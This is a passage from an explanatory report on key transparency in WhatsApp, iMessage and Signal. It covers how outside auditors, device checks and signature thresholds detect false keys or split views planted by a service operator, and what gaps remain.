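The times were measured on a test machine. The storage figures are calculations that assume 10 million key updates a day, the researchers' estimate for WhatsApp. They started from about 660 million downloads a year and three devices per user, which gives 5.4 million new keys a day, and roughly doubled that figure to allow for existing users. The real load turned out to be heavier. The estimate works out to about 7,000 updates a minute, but Meta reported tens of thousands. At 20,000 a minute, the queue would collect 100,000 changes in five minutes. The test machine needed 19 minutes to add that many, so WhatsApp's production system must be considerably faster.

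*Parakeet* also proposes a way to delete old entries, since a directory that only grows will eventually become slow and may conflict with users' right to erasure. The operator marks an entry for deletion and removes it in a later epoch, and Alice's phone has to check her history in between. Otherwise, an operator could delete the entries for her sixth key, give Bob the fifth as if it were current, and restore the sixth before she looked. WhatsApp's paper describes a simpler procedure. When a user deletes an account, WhatsApp overwrites the stored key data with a fixed marker, called a tombstone, and leaves the hashes in the tree. Every entry older than a tombstone must also be a tombstone, so the operator can't blank out a single key in the middle of a history.

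*Parakeet* relies on a group of witnesses to prevent split views. A phone accepts a tree head only if more than two-thirds of them have signed it. With four witnesses, three have to sign, so at least two would have to sign both of two conflicting tree heads. The design assumes that at most one of the four is dishonest. In tests with ten witnesses, the system handled about 800 updates a second.

WhatsApp's paper doesn't include these witnesses. The only signature in its design is the sequencer's, which WhatsApp presents as protection against split views. That signature stops an attacker who lacks the signing key, but WhatsApp has the key and could sign two different roots for the same epoch.

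### What Cloudflare signs

In September 2024 Cloudflare, an outside company that runs internet infrastructure for other businesses, took on part of this job. It was already helping browsers check the code of WhatsApp's web version. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, describe its auditor, Plexi, as two services that run separately.

The timestamping service does the work of a witness. For each new epoch, WhatsApp sends it a line in the form counter/previous/current. Meunier and Galicer give this example, shortened here because each hash has 64 digits:

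`1001/d0bbf29c…/e1006114…`

The epoch's number is 1001, the root of the tree before the update begins with d0bbf29c, and the root after it begins with e1006114. Cloudflare checks that the number follows the last one and that neither the number nor the new root has appeared before. It then adds the time and signs. The signature covers the time, the epoch number and the new root, according to *Key Transparency Auditor*, Cloudflare's documentation for the service. If WhatsApp later requested a signature for another epoch 1001 with a different root, Cloudflare would refuse.

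The tree validation service audits the log by downloading WhatsApp's append-only proof for the epoch, making its own copy and verifying it. This takes far more computing than a signature. *WhatsApp Key Transparency*, a 2024 slide deck by Lawlor and Lewi, two of the directory's engineers, gives the size of a proof as about 200 MB. Cloudflare's usual lightweight servers can validate only small updates, so Cloudflare runs this check on a separate system and then marks the epoch as verified.

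Cloudflare's published example of a finished check is epoch 489,193, whose root begins with cbe5097a. Cloudflare signed it on 23 September 2024 at 16:53:45 UTC. Its command-line tool reports success for both the signature and the proof, and anyone can install it and repeat the calculation.

### How a false key passes

Neither service receives a name, a phone number or a public key, so Cloudflare, like any log auditor, can't tell whether a new key really belongs to the user it is registered to. If someone who controls WhatsApp's servers registers their own key as Alice's key 7, the next epoch adds one entry for key 7 and another that marks key 6 as stale. Because the update doesn't delete or alter any existing entries, Cloudflare marks the epoch as verified, just as it would if Alice had bought another phone.

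Alice therefore has to notice, and her phone gives her only limited help. When she opens a contact's encryption page, the app checks that her own current key is the one in the directory. While key 7 is listed, the server can't prove that her real key is current, so the check fails. The server could delay that failure by replying that her key is pending, since that reply comes without proof, but the app eventually treats a missing proof as a failure.

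A more careful attacker would wait until Bob had fetched key 7 and then add Alice's real key again as key 8. The false key would need to be current for only one epoch, and after that her phone's check of her current key would pass.

A brief key swap would still appear in Alice's key history, since Cloudflare would catch any attempt to remove it. But in August 2023 WhatsApp's app did not yet request key histories, though WhatsApp intended to add this later. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), which announced the same system for Messenger, mentions only the checking of contacts' keys. Unless WhatsApp has since added the history check, Alice's phone still does not request the history that would reveal the swap.

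### Gaps in the chain

Cloudflare's record starts at epoch 458,298, when WhatsApp began sharing data with it. An append-only proof compares one version of a tree with the next, so the auditor has to accept the first version as it stands. If WhatsApp had deleted or rewritten an entry before that epoch, none of Cloudflare's later checks would reveal it. A false key that was still in the tree at that point is less of a problem, because a check of the user's key history could find it. WhatsApp was already offering public proofs in August 2023, so other people may have checked some of the earlier epochs. (At one epoch every five minutes, 458,298 epochs would take more than four years. Either the early ones came faster or WhatsApp started counting long before the launch.)

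Cloudflare also deletes the timestamping service's record of each epoch after about a month. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because epoch numbers must increase one at a time, so WhatsApp couldn't simply return to an old number, and a second signature for an old epoch would carry a new date. Amazon also keeps the matching proof for at least five years. But once Cloudflare deletes its record, the service relies only on the rule about consecutive numbers to avoid signing that epoch twice.

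The delay between signing and validation matters more. When Cloudflare signs an epoch, it has seen only one root for that number, but it hasn't yet checked the tree. At the Real World Crypto conference in March 2025, Galicer and colleagues described two signatures in the same format but with different keys. The witness signs immediately, and the monitor, their name for the part that validates the tree, signs later. They acknowledged that checking later delays the detection of problems. A phone that relied on the immediate signature could be using a tree that later failed validation.

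Cloudflare also lets a log's operator end a chain by marking the log as disabled and registering a new one if the old log is corrupted, lost or too large to maintain. Galicer and colleagues' plan for a corrupted log includes restoring a backup, starting again from the last good state or from nothing, and telling the public. Anyone who follows the log would see a new start. But Cloudflare would again have to accept the new log's first tree as given, and WhatsApp could offer a reason for any break with the old log.

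### Does the app require Cloudflare's signature?

Neither company has published anything showing that WhatsApp's app rejects an epoch that lacks Cloudflare's signature. WhatsApp's 2023 paper, the most detailed account of the app's checks, mentions only WhatsApp's own signature, but it appeared a year before Cloudflare's announcement. Lawlor and Lewi list what the server sends to a phone: the contact's latest key, the root, an inclusion proof and a signature on the root. They don't mention a second signature. Cloudflare's documentation, updated in 2026, says that the operator "can then distribute these signatures to its end-users", but not whether WhatsApp does.

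One weak hint that the app might check for it is that the plan for a corrupted log ends with a new release of WhatsApp. That would make sense if the app contained details of Cloudflare's auditor, but WhatsApp's own verification key is also built into the app, and replacing it would require a new release too.

If the app doesn't require the signature, Cloudflare can't prevent a split view. WhatsApp could send Cloudflare one version of epoch 1001 and Bob's phone another, both with valid WhatsApp signatures. To expose the split, someone would have to extract the root from Bob's phone and compare it with the public record. According to WhatsApp's paper, this comparison is possible, but the app shows the user only the result of its check. An ordinary user couldn't make the comparison, but a researcher with the right tools could, and a root that WhatsApp had signed but never published would be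 strong evidence against the company.

### One known auditor, and no recorded failure

Anyone can download the proofs and check them. In its documentation, Cloudflare invites people who run their own auditor to add it to a list, but in May 2026 the list contained only Cloudflare. Others may be checking privately, but no other organisation is known to check every epoch and publish the results.

Galicer and colleagues gave three reasons for this. Key transparency is new, and few people understand what it guarantees with and without an audit. There are several designs, and a tool built for one doesn't work for another, though a standard is on the way. And real services are so large that auditing them is expensive, or too slow on ordinary equipment.

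The directory's scale makes auditing harder but probably doesn't prevent it. At 200 MB every five minutes, an auditor would download about 58 GB a day, which a university or a mid-sized company could manage. In the *Parakeet* tests, a cheap machine verified a batch of 1,024 updates in about 0.07 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 updates would take seven seconds. WhatsApp's much larger tree would add to this, but five minutes leaves plenty of time. A bigger obstacle may be that auditors get no reward for the work. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of this kind of data structure by Malvai, Falzon and colleagues, still lists realistic models of auditing among the open research questions.

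The same survey explains why more auditors of this kind wouldn't solve Alice's problem. The strongest guarantee it defines is that a reader gets what the rightful owner last wrote, but this applies only if owners look after their own secret keys. Users of messaging apps can't be relied on to do that because they lose their phones, so a key directory can offer at most one consistent history.

No audit is known to have failed. Galicer and colleagues reported in March 2025 that neither the log nor the auditor had become corrupted, despite outages they called "hiccups". By then, WhatsApp was supposed to publish an epoch every 30 seconds. When publication stopped, changes piled up and the proofs grew to six times their usual size, which was more than Cloudflare had planned for and slowed validation. More frequent epochs keep the proofs small, but they also require WhatsApp and its auditor to be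 available almost continuously.

This record is good evidence that WhatsApp has not rewritten its directory since Cloudflare began checking. It says nothing about false keys.

Meta also paid for an outside review of the AKD code, and people call this review an audit too. Three consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent two weeks on it (Bakos Lang 2023, *Public Report*). They found faults, which the developers then fixed. A code review can establish whether the program would detect a deleted entry, but not whether WhatsApp has ever deleted one.

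### Messenger and the backups

Meta extended the system to Messenger in November 2025, using the same code and auditor, Cloudflare. Messenger lists a key for every device a user has logged in on, so its directory changes even faster than WhatsApp's. Meta reported an epoch about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys. Even 200,000 per epoch would be 144 million a day, more than 14 times the load the *Parakeet* researchers had planned for. The directory already held billions of entries at launch, and Meta's engineers had to shorten the proofs that phones receive. Messenger's automatic check covers one-to-one chats. Cloudflare shows the latest epochs of both directories on a public dashboard.

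In 2026 Meta gave Cloudflare a similar role for encrypted backups. Secure hardware at Meta protects the codes that unlock these backups, and a user's app needs the hardware's public keys. According to daily.dev's summary, *How Meta is strengthening end-to-end encrypted backups*, Messenger now receives those keys in a bundle signed by both Meta and Cloudflare, so in this case the outside signature reaches the user's app. Cloudflare also keeps the audit log.

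## Apple's Contact Key Verification, where users' devices do the checking

iMessage was late to offer any check on its keys. When Vasile et al. (2019), in *Ghost trace on the wire?*, surveyed the problem, its users couldn't even compare codes by hand. Apple (2022) announced Contact Key Verification three years later and released it in December 2023 with iOS 17.2. The feature is optional, and Apple offered it to people who face unusual threats, such as journalists, human rights activists and government officials.

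WhatsApp relies on Cloudflare to check that its directory only grows. Apple has users' devices do much of this checking, and the devices also compare results with each other. Apple's October 2023 post *Advancing iMessage security* explains the design.

### Two services and a private list

Every iMessage device has its own keys. If Alice has a phone and a laptop, Apple's Identity Directory Service (IDS) lists two public keys for her, and Bob's phone encrypts his messages for both. An attacker who controls IDS can therefore add a third device to Alice's list without replacing either key. That device will receive copies of Bob's messages while her own devices go on working normally. According to Apple's *iMessage security overview*, all of a user's devices display an alert when a new one joins the account, with no opt-in required. But an attacker who controls the directory might be able to suppress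 that alert.

Apple's second service, Key Transparency (KT), keeps a log-backed map of the kind Google designed, with a VRF to hide the names. When a device signs in, IDS sends the device's details to KT, which usually adds them to the map within minutes. Until then, KT provides a signed promise to add them, as a CONIKS server does, and users' devices check that KT adds them within 48 hours. WhatsApp provides no such promise while a key is pending.

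When Alice writes to Bob, her phone gets his keys from IDS and checks that KT has the same ones. This catches an attacker who changes only IDS's responses, but not one who registers a false device through IDS in the usual way, because IDS passes the false entry on to KT and the keys in both services match.

Alice's own devices have to catch that. They periodically look up her account in both services and compare the result with a list of her devices that they keep in iCloud, encrypted so that Apple can neither read nor change it. If the services list a device that isn't on the private list, she gets a notification. According to WhatsApp's 2023 paper, its app makes a similar check only when the user opens a particular page.

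One of Alice's devices also makes an account key, which iCloud Keychain, Apple's encrypted store for passwords and keys, copies to her other devices. Each device uses the account key to sign its own public key. Without that key, an attacker can't sign for an extra device, so they have to list a false account key for Alice too.

### An attacker who controls both services

Now suppose the attacker controls both IDS and KT and keeps two versions of the directory. Almost everyone's devices, including Alice's, get the true version, but Bob's phone gets a version with a false entry for Alice. In the toy directory used earlier, the true version has root 24, and replacing Alice's 12 with 52 changes the root to 44. IDS and KT match within each version, and Alice's check of her own account finds nothing wrong.

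Bob's phone requires an append-only proof each time the log grows, so an attacker who shows Bob a separate version of the log has to maintain that version from then on, as in CONIKS.

Apple's devices also put the latest log hash they have seen into the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages, a technique called gossip. Suppose an attacker has shown Bob a different log from the one Carol sees, and Bob's phone includes its log hash in a message to Carol. Carol's phone checks whether that hash and its own belong to one growing log, and the check fails because no proof can connect them. The attacker can't read Bob's messages to Carol, so they can't remove the hash or tell which messages contain one. They could block all of Bob's messages to other people, but he would soon notice.

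Devices can detect the split even through the conversation under attack. If the attacker has only added a device, Alice's real phone still receives Bob's messages, including any log hash. To keep Bob's hash from reaching her, the attacker would have to replace all of Alice's keys, decrypt each message, change the hash and forward the message. They would also need a false entry for Bob in Alice's version of the log, because iMessage devices sign what they send.

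*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) reported almost no real-world use of gossip for logs of this kind. Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul have since built a similar scheme into Signal's Android app and simulated its use by 12,000 people (*Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, 2026). With 20% of them taking part and a log hash in about 5% of messages, the system produced evidence of a targeted split in about five minutes. Adding a hash made a message 119 bytes longer. At a rate of 5%, the chance that 100 messages in a row carry no hash is 0.6% (0.95^100).

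Apple hasn't given its own percentage. Its post also doesn't make clear whether the devices of people who haven't opted in exchange log hashes, which would greatly affect how quickly a split was discovered.

### What the devices can miss

A split view is permanent, as McMillion says, but it is "easily detectable" only if messages pass between people who hold different versions of the log. *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* (2022), which considers using people's apps as auditors, identifies the same condition. If Bob uses iMessage only to write to Alice, and the attacker relays everything between them, no honest log hash reaches him. An attacker could also give a false version to a whole closed group whose members write only to each other.

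A new phone is also vulnerable because it has no earlier log hash to compare with, so it accepts whichever version of the log it receives first. Fasllija and colleagues accept this weakness in their own scheme because the first message from someone with the true version can still reveal that the two were shown different versions.

Some attacks don't need a split view. Apple's devices verify append-only logs, but Google's engineers found that a map has no short append-only proof. An attacker could therefore briefly list a false device for Alice and remove it before her devices next checked. The log of map roots would have grown correctly, and all users would have the same log. Apple acknowledges that only third-party auditors can detect certain inconsistencies, but doesn't list them. This is probably one, because detecting it requires someone to process every change to the map.

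### The contact verification code

Alice and Bob can avoid relying on the log by comparing codes. Aragon's *Contact Key Verification has finally arrived in iOS 17.2* describes an eight-digit code that the two read to each other in person or over a call. WhatsApp's security code is much longer because a short code taken directly from a hash of the keys would be insecure. If such a code had only eight digits, an attacker could generate keys until one produced the right digits. That would take about 100 million tries, which a computer can easily do.

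Apple uses the Vaudenay SAS protocol to prevent this. Each phone picks a random number and sends a commitment to that number and its account key. The phones wait until both commitments have arrived before revealing their numbers and combining them into the code. An attacker between the phones has to commit to numbers before seeing the real ones, and so gets only one guess per comparison, with a 1 in 100 million chance of success.

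The code verifies the account key, not the keys of particular devices. When Alice buys a new phone, iCloud Keychain gives it the same account key, which the phone uses to sign its new public key. Bob doesn't have to compare codes again, though on WhatsApp he would. His devices store a hash of Alice's account key with her contact card, and if the directory lists a different account key, an error appears in their conversation. Public figures can post a longer-lived public code, which lets a stranger check their account key before sending a first message.

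### No known outside auditor

Apple's post says that external parties can audit WhatsApp's directory, but it doesn't say this about Apple's own. Apple launched key transparency with an internal auditing service and wrote that it planned to share more about its "public auditing strategy in 2024".

As of December 2026, Apple is not known to have published proofs for outsiders to check or to have named an outside auditor. In their March 2025 timeline, Galicer and colleagues mention public auditing only for WhatsApp. The Next Web's *Automatic key verification* (August 2026) names outside auditors for WhatsApp and Signal but doesn't mention Apple. Apple may have a private auditing arrangement, but that would give outsiders nothing to check. Fasllija and colleagues write that current services leave the detection of split views to a few third-party auditors, but that description doesn't fit iMessage.

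An internal auditor can still find software faults and catch an intruder who has broken into KT but not into the auditing service. But it gives users no independent evidence about Apple itself, even though Apple's stated design requirements include protection against the directory's operator.

Apple attributed the delay to the log's size. The log received more than two billion entries a week, while the largest logs of website certificates had taken about four years to reach two billion. Apple's rate is about a million entries every five minutes. The cheap machine in the *Parakeet* tests could verify a million updates in a little over a minute. Apple's tree is larger and its design is different, so verification could take several times longer, but these figures suggest that an outside audit would be possible, though expensive.

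### Who has it switched on

Apple made the feature optional because, it said, the vast majority of users will never be the target of a sophisticated attack. To opt in, a user needs two-factor sign-in and iCloud Keychain, and has to update every device or sign it out of iMessage, as The Eclectic Light Company's *How you can now verify iMessage contacts* (2023) explains. Apple hasn't published how many people use the feature. The size of the log suggests that Apple records everyone's keys, including those of the many people whose devices never check them.

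A small share of users could in principle protect everyone else. Suppose a share *q* of users has opted in, and an attacker who doesn't know which ones adds a false device to *N* accounts chosen at random. If the false devices stay until the next check, the chance that at least one victim gets an alert is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

| Accounts attacked | Share of users who must opt in for a 95% chance of detection |
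|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

On these assumptions, even a few users in 10,000 would be enough to make mass interception risky. Alerts about a contact are rarer than alerts about one's own account, because both people must have opted in. If 1% of users opted in at random, these alerts would cover only one conversation in 10,000.

But an attacker who controls the directory can see who has opted in, because Apple stores each user's opt-in state in their IDS entry. The attacker could choose to intercept only people who haven't opted in, and these checks would alert nobody, however many accounts were involved. The table therefore applies only to an attacker who can't see the opt-in state or doesn't check it.

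*Safety in Numbers* (2016) shows how much harder it is for a service to deceive one user when it can't tell its users apart. Suppose 100 anonymous users each request the same record three times, and the service wants to deceive one of them without giving anyone inconsistent answers. It has to give the false answer to the same person every time. After the first round, it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking that person in the second, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking them in both the second and third. For *N* users and *M* rounds, its best chance of success is *N*^(1 − *M*).

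Apple records the opt-in state because Bob's phone has to know whether to expect checks on Alice's account, and because an attacker could otherwise turn her checks off unnoticed. Her devices compare the recorded state with their private copy, and Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification* explains that her contacts get an alert if she turns the feature off. So the people who opt in are well protected, and they may include many of the most likely targets, but they do little to protect anyone else. The directory also gives whoever controls it a list of people who think they might be targets.

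### Apple also writes the app

Apple supplies the software that runs all of these checks. That software verifies the proofs, exchanges the log hashes, displays the alerts and encrypts the private list of devices. McMillion's draft standard assumes that users get a log's public key and settings through a trustworthy channel, which for iMessage is presumably Apple's own software.

Apple also decides what its users get warned about. It wanted alerts to be "rare and accurate", but it tells users on its help page that an alert may come from a faulty device or a sophisticated attacker. If the service is unavailable, Apple suggests checking again later, so an attacker who could cause an outage might gain some time.

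Fleishman (2026), in *Is your secure iMessage conversation actually secure?*, found a related weakness in the Messages app. When iMessage fails, the app can switch a conversation to RCS or SMS, which may not be encrypted and which Contact Key Verification can't protect. The only sign of the change is a small grey line in the chat. One of Fleishman's group chats lost its encryption this way when a new person joined. Fleishman considers a breach unlikely for now, and notes that known attacks on iMessage have exploited devices and backups instead of the core protocol.

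Apple's best reply is that outsiders can examine its app. In *Private Cloud Compute*, a post about its AI servers, Apple says researchers can inspect the software on its devices. If Apple removed the checks from everyone's phone, a researcher could find the change and publish it, which could badly damage Apple's reputation. This is a fairly strong reason to doubt that Apple would release a version without the checks to all users.

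Inspection by researchers is much weaker against an altered app sent to one person, because researchers examine their own phones, not the target's. For its AI servers, Apple publishes a log of approved software, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server running anything else. Its description of Contact Key Verification mentions no such log for the Messages app. In a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple described its AI server software as the first on any of its platforms to include the bootloader and the security chip's firmware in readable form. Until then, researchers could still study the checks in the Messages app, which is separate from both, but they couldn't read all the software it runs on.

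## Signal's three auditors and the draft internet standard

Signal launched automatic key verification on 11 August 2026, about three years after WhatsApp and Apple introduced their systems. Its app requires signatures from three auditors, two of them outside Signal. No public evidence shows that WhatsApp's app requires Cloudflare's signature, and Apple has no known outside auditor, so Signal has gone further than either in requiring outside audits. But its users have to manually start the check for each contact, which is a serious weakness.

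### From a phone number to a key

Signal's directory combines the two kinds of tree described earlier, using a log tree to record each new version of the prefix tree in order. Yen compares the log tree to a ledger to which a clerk can only add pages, and the prefix tree to an index book that the clerk reissues with every new page.

In Signal-unofficial's *key-transparency-server*, a copy of Signal's server code, a lookup goes from a phone number to an internal account number, then from the account number to a public key. The log covers both steps. If it covered only the second, an attacker who controlled the server could answer a request for Alice's phone number with their own account number, and the attacker's key would still match the log. McMillion considers a directory with that gap no safer than one without key transparency.

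Bob's phone can find Alice by reading only a few versions of the index. Suppose the log has 100 entries and Alice joined in entry 30. The phone starts with version 50, which lists her, so she joined then or earlier. Version 25 doesn't list her, so she joined later than that. Versions 37 and 31 list her, 28 and 29 don't, and 30 does. The phone has read seven of the 100 versions. Yen writes that in a log with a billion entries, it would have to read 30 at most.

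Alice's phone can follow the same path. It checks only the versions that a search for her would reach, whereas a CONIKS phone had to check every version. The real procedure is more complicated because people change their keys and the log grows between searches.

### The check that Bob has to start

Alice's app periodically looks up her phone number and username, without her having to do anything. According to Trail of Bits, the security company that runs one of the auditors, the app confirms that all the keys listed for her account belong to her devices.

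Bob has to start the check of Alice's key himself. He opens her profile, chooses "View Safety Number" and taps "Verify automatically". If the key in the log matches the one on his phone, the app shows a green tick and the words "Encryption verified".

Until he does this, his app uses the key the server gave it, so an attacker who controls the server could send Bob a false key without changing the log. Alice's own check would find her real key in the log, and the auditors would find a correctly built log. Only Bob could discover the attack, by running the check or comparing safety numbers. As with WhatsApp, this protection works better against mass interception than against an attack on one person who never opens the page.

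Signal has an advantage over Apple, whose directory records who has opted in to checking. Signal's app sends lookups without identifying the user's account, so the server has no ready-made list of people who check their contacts. Signal might still be able to guess who they are from the network addresses of their requests.

The green tick confirms that the key on Bob's phone matches the one in the log, not that Alice made it. If an attacker added a false key to the log a minute ago, Bob gets a tick for that key, and the attack continues until Alice's next check. Yen describes that check as a lookup of her latest record, so it could miss the swap if the attacker had already restored her real key. Bob would then have to check again, see that the key had changed, and ask Alice about it.

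Yen's claim that these checks together "provide the same assurance as manually verifying safety numbers" is too strong. Two people who compare safety numbers while a false key is in place detect the key immediately, without having to trust an auditor. Automatic verification should detect it eventually, if both people keep checking.

### Two outsiders and Signal

According to Trail of Bits, Signal's app requires a signature from each of three auditors, one of which Signal runs itself. Many accounts of the launch said there were only two, and The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* asked whether a third would appear, since two "is not obviously enough". The mistake probably arose because Yen's post names only the two outside companies.

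Like Apple's internal auditing service, Signal's own auditor gives users no protection against the company, so only the two outside auditors count toward that protection.

Trail of Bits keeps its own copy of the directory's tree, updates it with every new entry and periodically signs the tree head. It has promised to sign only one continuous history. It says it will announce any change of signing key or reset of its auditor, since a reset would leave a gap like the one before Cloudflare's first WhatsApp epoch.

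Signal publishes a reference auditor, written in Java, that others can run. Trail of Bits instead wrote its own from the specification. *Signal Key Transparency Auditor* (2025) is about 1,500 lines of Rust and first appeared a year before the launch. If all three auditors ran Signal's program, one fault in it could make them all accept the same bad update. A separately written program probably wouldn't have the same fault, so it wouldn't sign the update. It wouldn't protect against a mistake in the specification, because both programs would implement that mistake. CONIKS had a mistake of this kind in its formula for hiding names.

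Trail of Bits also receives no payment from Signal or anyone else for this service, so Signal can't pressure it by threatening to withhold a fee. But an unpaid auditor has less reason to continue if the work becomes a burden. If Trail of Bits stopped signing, automatic verification would fail for everyone within about a week, unless Signal changed the list of auditors that its app requires.

The Next Web also raises the concern that Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal. Cloudflare can't approve a false history of Signal's log without the other two auditors. But a long outage at Cloudflare could interrupt the auditing of both services at once.

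### A week before any warning

Auditors need time to process updates, so the app requires only that all three have signed some version in the same history within the last seven days, not necessarily the latest tree head. According to Trail of Bits, a fully malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for at most a week before apps started showing warnings.

Suppose all three auditors sign the true log at noon on Monday. An attacker who controls Signal's servers then starts a second version for Bob, with a false key for Alice. The auditors never receive this version and go on signing the true one. Bob's version extends the log they signed on Monday, so his app accepts it until noon the next Monday, when those signatures are seven days old. The attacker has newer signatures, but they belong to the true log, and no append-only proof can connect that log to Bob's version. After that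 noon, Bob's app displays a warning the next time it fetches a tree head.

By default, Signal's reference auditor signs once an hour or after a million updates, whichever comes first. Users get a warning only after an auditor has gone seven days without signing, which is 168 missed signatures at the hourly rate. Signal hasn't explained why it chose seven days, but the likely reason is outages. All three auditors have to sign, so a limit of a few hours would cause false alarms whenever one of them was down for an afternoon.

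The same delay applies when an auditor finds a problem. The reference auditor stops signing tree heads after an inconsistent update. Its instructions don't describe a public alarm, so unless the auditor's staff speak up, users learn of the problem only when the old signatures expire.

An attacker might avoid the warning. Bob's phone can detect the split only because it stores the tree heads it has received, and reinstalling the app deletes them. McMillion notes that an operator could force a user to log out and register again. If the attacker did this on the sixth day and then gave Bob the true log, his phone would have no earlier tree heads to compare it with. Bob would notice the logout but might assume it was a fault.

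McMillion suggests that an app could refuse any key too new for the auditors to have checked. Under Signal's limit, users could then have to wait up to a week to write to someone who has just registered a key, and few would accept that.

The warning is also vague. If Alice's app can't verify the log, or finds a key it doesn't recognise, it shows a message that automatic key verification "is currently unavailable for your device". The feature can also be unavailable for harmless reasons. Signal's help page *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists several for checks of a contact, including a wrong clock setting, and states that a missing status "does not indicate a compromised chat".

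McMillion takes a stricter view. A log's operator can always refuse requests that would expose its misconduct, so users who repeatedly can't check their own entries can't tell a fault from an attack, and the app should tell them so. Signal is right that most failures will be harmless, and its advice to compare safety numbers is sound either way. But users who have just read that the failure means nothing have little reason to follow that advice.

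### What Signal says the system can't do

Signal acknowledges several limits. Its auditors can't judge whether an entry is true, and Bob can't run the check unless his phone has Alice's number. By default, Signal doesn't show a user's number to others, so people who met through usernames usually have to compare safety numbers instead. Some chose a username to avoid revealing their number, and some of these people may have more reason than most to fear interception.

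The check also stops working if Alice changes her number and Bob still has the old one. Her key and their encrypted chat are unaffected, but Bob's phone can't tell whether this happened or the server interfered. Yen advises him to ask her through another channel.

Finally, the log doesn't show who controls an account. If someone takes over Alice's account and registers a new key, the log correctly lists that key as the account's. Bob may see that the safety number has changed, but he has to find out why himself. Signal adds that the feature doesn't stop people from pretending to be another person or a business.

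### The draft standard and its three modes

Signal built its system from an earlier draft of a protocol by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and modified it for its own needs. The IETF work now consists of two documents. McMillion's architecture document explains the ways to run a key directory and what each guarantees. The protocol document, by McMillion and Linker, specifies the messages and calculations.

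The newest version of the architecture document is dated 1 November 2026. The IETF's steering group had it on the agenda for 3 December, with enough support to pass. It will be an informational document, not a standard. The protocol is meant to become the standard, but it is still with the working group.

McMillion's June version called a split view "permanent and easily detectable". The November version drops "easily" and states that an app is not secure unless its users have a trusted third party, an anonymous way to query the log, or a way to compare tree heads with each other.

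The architecture allows three modes. In one, contact monitoring, the operator runs the log without any third party. Alice regularly checks her own entry, and if Bob looks it up when it is very new, his phone has to check later that the operator didn't remove it before she could see it. Even if Alice has since blocked Bob, the server has to let his phone finish this check.

Signal uses the third-party auditing mode, in which the operator still runs the log, but an outside auditor checks each change and regularly signs the tree head. An auditor can start at any point in the log's history, so users' apps check that the auditor started early enough to cover the entry they are looking up.

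In third-party management, an outside company, the manager, stores and runs the log. The operator decides who may make requests and signs each new key before the manager adds it, so the operator and manager can limit each other. If the operator signs a false key for Alice, an honest manager publishes it where her phone will find it. If the manager invents a key, users' phones reject it because it lacks the operator's signature. The operator also has to check that the manager isn't showing different versions of the log to different people.

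| Mode | What users have to assume | What the third party learns |
|---|---|---|
| Contact monitoring | Everyone who looks up a new key completes the later check, and users regularly look for split views | There is no third party |
| Third-party auditing | The operator and the auditor don't collude | The number of changes, their order and their approximate times |
| Third-party management | The operator and the manager don't collude | Almost everything the operator knows, including names, keys, past changes and how often people look up each name |

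Management offers the best protection to people whose phones lose their records, and McMillion recommends it where an operator could force such a loss. But it requires the operator to give another company a list of its users and information about how popular they are. A service like Signal, which tries to collect as little data as possible, would have good reason to prefer auditing.

None of these modes establishes that a new key is genuine. McMillion leaves that judgment to the entry's owner, a user who either makes every change to the entry or must be told about every change. The log is meant to ensure that the owner can see whatever other people see. The operator may restrict most requests but must always let owners check their own entries.

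The protection is therefore weak for an abandoned account. A log may discard old entries after a set period, so an attacker could add a false key to a dormant account and later replace it, and the evidence might expire before the owner returned. The definition of an owner also fits a key much better than it fits an agent's action, which may affect several people who don't know the log has an entry about them.

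McMillion also gives a procedure for replacing a failed log, and it is stricter than Cloudflare's plan for a corrupted WhatsApp log. The operator gives all users the final tree head of the old log. Their phones finish checking the old log up to that point, and the owner of each entry then verifies that the operator copied it correctly into the new log. If an attacker has stolen the old log's signing key, the operator has to authenticate the final tree head in some other way.

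### How many auditors have to sign

McMillion and Linker's protocol has room for only one auditor's key. To make collusion harder, McMillion allows several independent organisations to act as one auditor and produce a joint signature, provided that a majority of them take part. Signal's app instead requires three separate signatures.

Suppose there are *n* auditors, of whom *k* must sign and *c* are dishonest. An operator that wants to show two versions of the log needs *k* signatures on each, or 2*k* in all. An honest auditor signs only one version, but a dishonest one will sign both, so the operator can collect at most *n* + *c* signatures. It can therefore succeed only if *c* is at least 2*k* − *n*.

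| Signatures required | Dishonest auditors needed for a split view | Auditors that can stop signing without causing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 |

If a phone needs only one of the three auditors' signatures, less than a majority, the operator could send version A to Cloudflare and version B to Trail of Bits. Each auditor would sign the version it received without breaking any rule. Alice's phone would then accept A, and Bob's would accept B.

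Requiring signatures from two of the three auditors would not stop Signal from getting two different versions of the directory approved, because its own auditor could sign both. Cloudflare would supply the second signature for version A and Trail of Bits the second for version B, even though both were honest. Valsorda's key server has the same weakness.

Requiring all three signatures removes this weakness, because Signal could then maintain a split view only if both outsiders colluded with it.

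The drawback of requiring all three signatures is that any one auditor can stop verification. Suppose each auditor has a 1% chance per year of going more than seven days without signing, and these failures are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. If two signatures were enough, verification would stop only if two auditors were out of action at the same time, which would have at most a 0.03% chance of happening. The seven-day limit makes requiring all three more practical, because shorter outages don't stop verification.

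If Signal added a third outside auditor and the app required three signatures out of four, one auditor could fail without affecting users. Signal would then have to collude with one of the three outsiders to create a split view. That is safer than requiring two signatures out of three, but less safe than the present rule, under which both outsiders would have to be dishonest.

### Asking the same question anonymously

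Users can also check for split views without relying on auditors, by requesting the tree head a second time over an anonymous connection. A server that keeps more than one version can't reliably send the one that user saw before, because it can't identify the user.

Suppose Alice has the true version and Bob has the false one, and each makes five anonymous requests. The chance that neither detects the split is at most 1 in 1,024, the same as for the CONIKS cross-check with honest witnesses.

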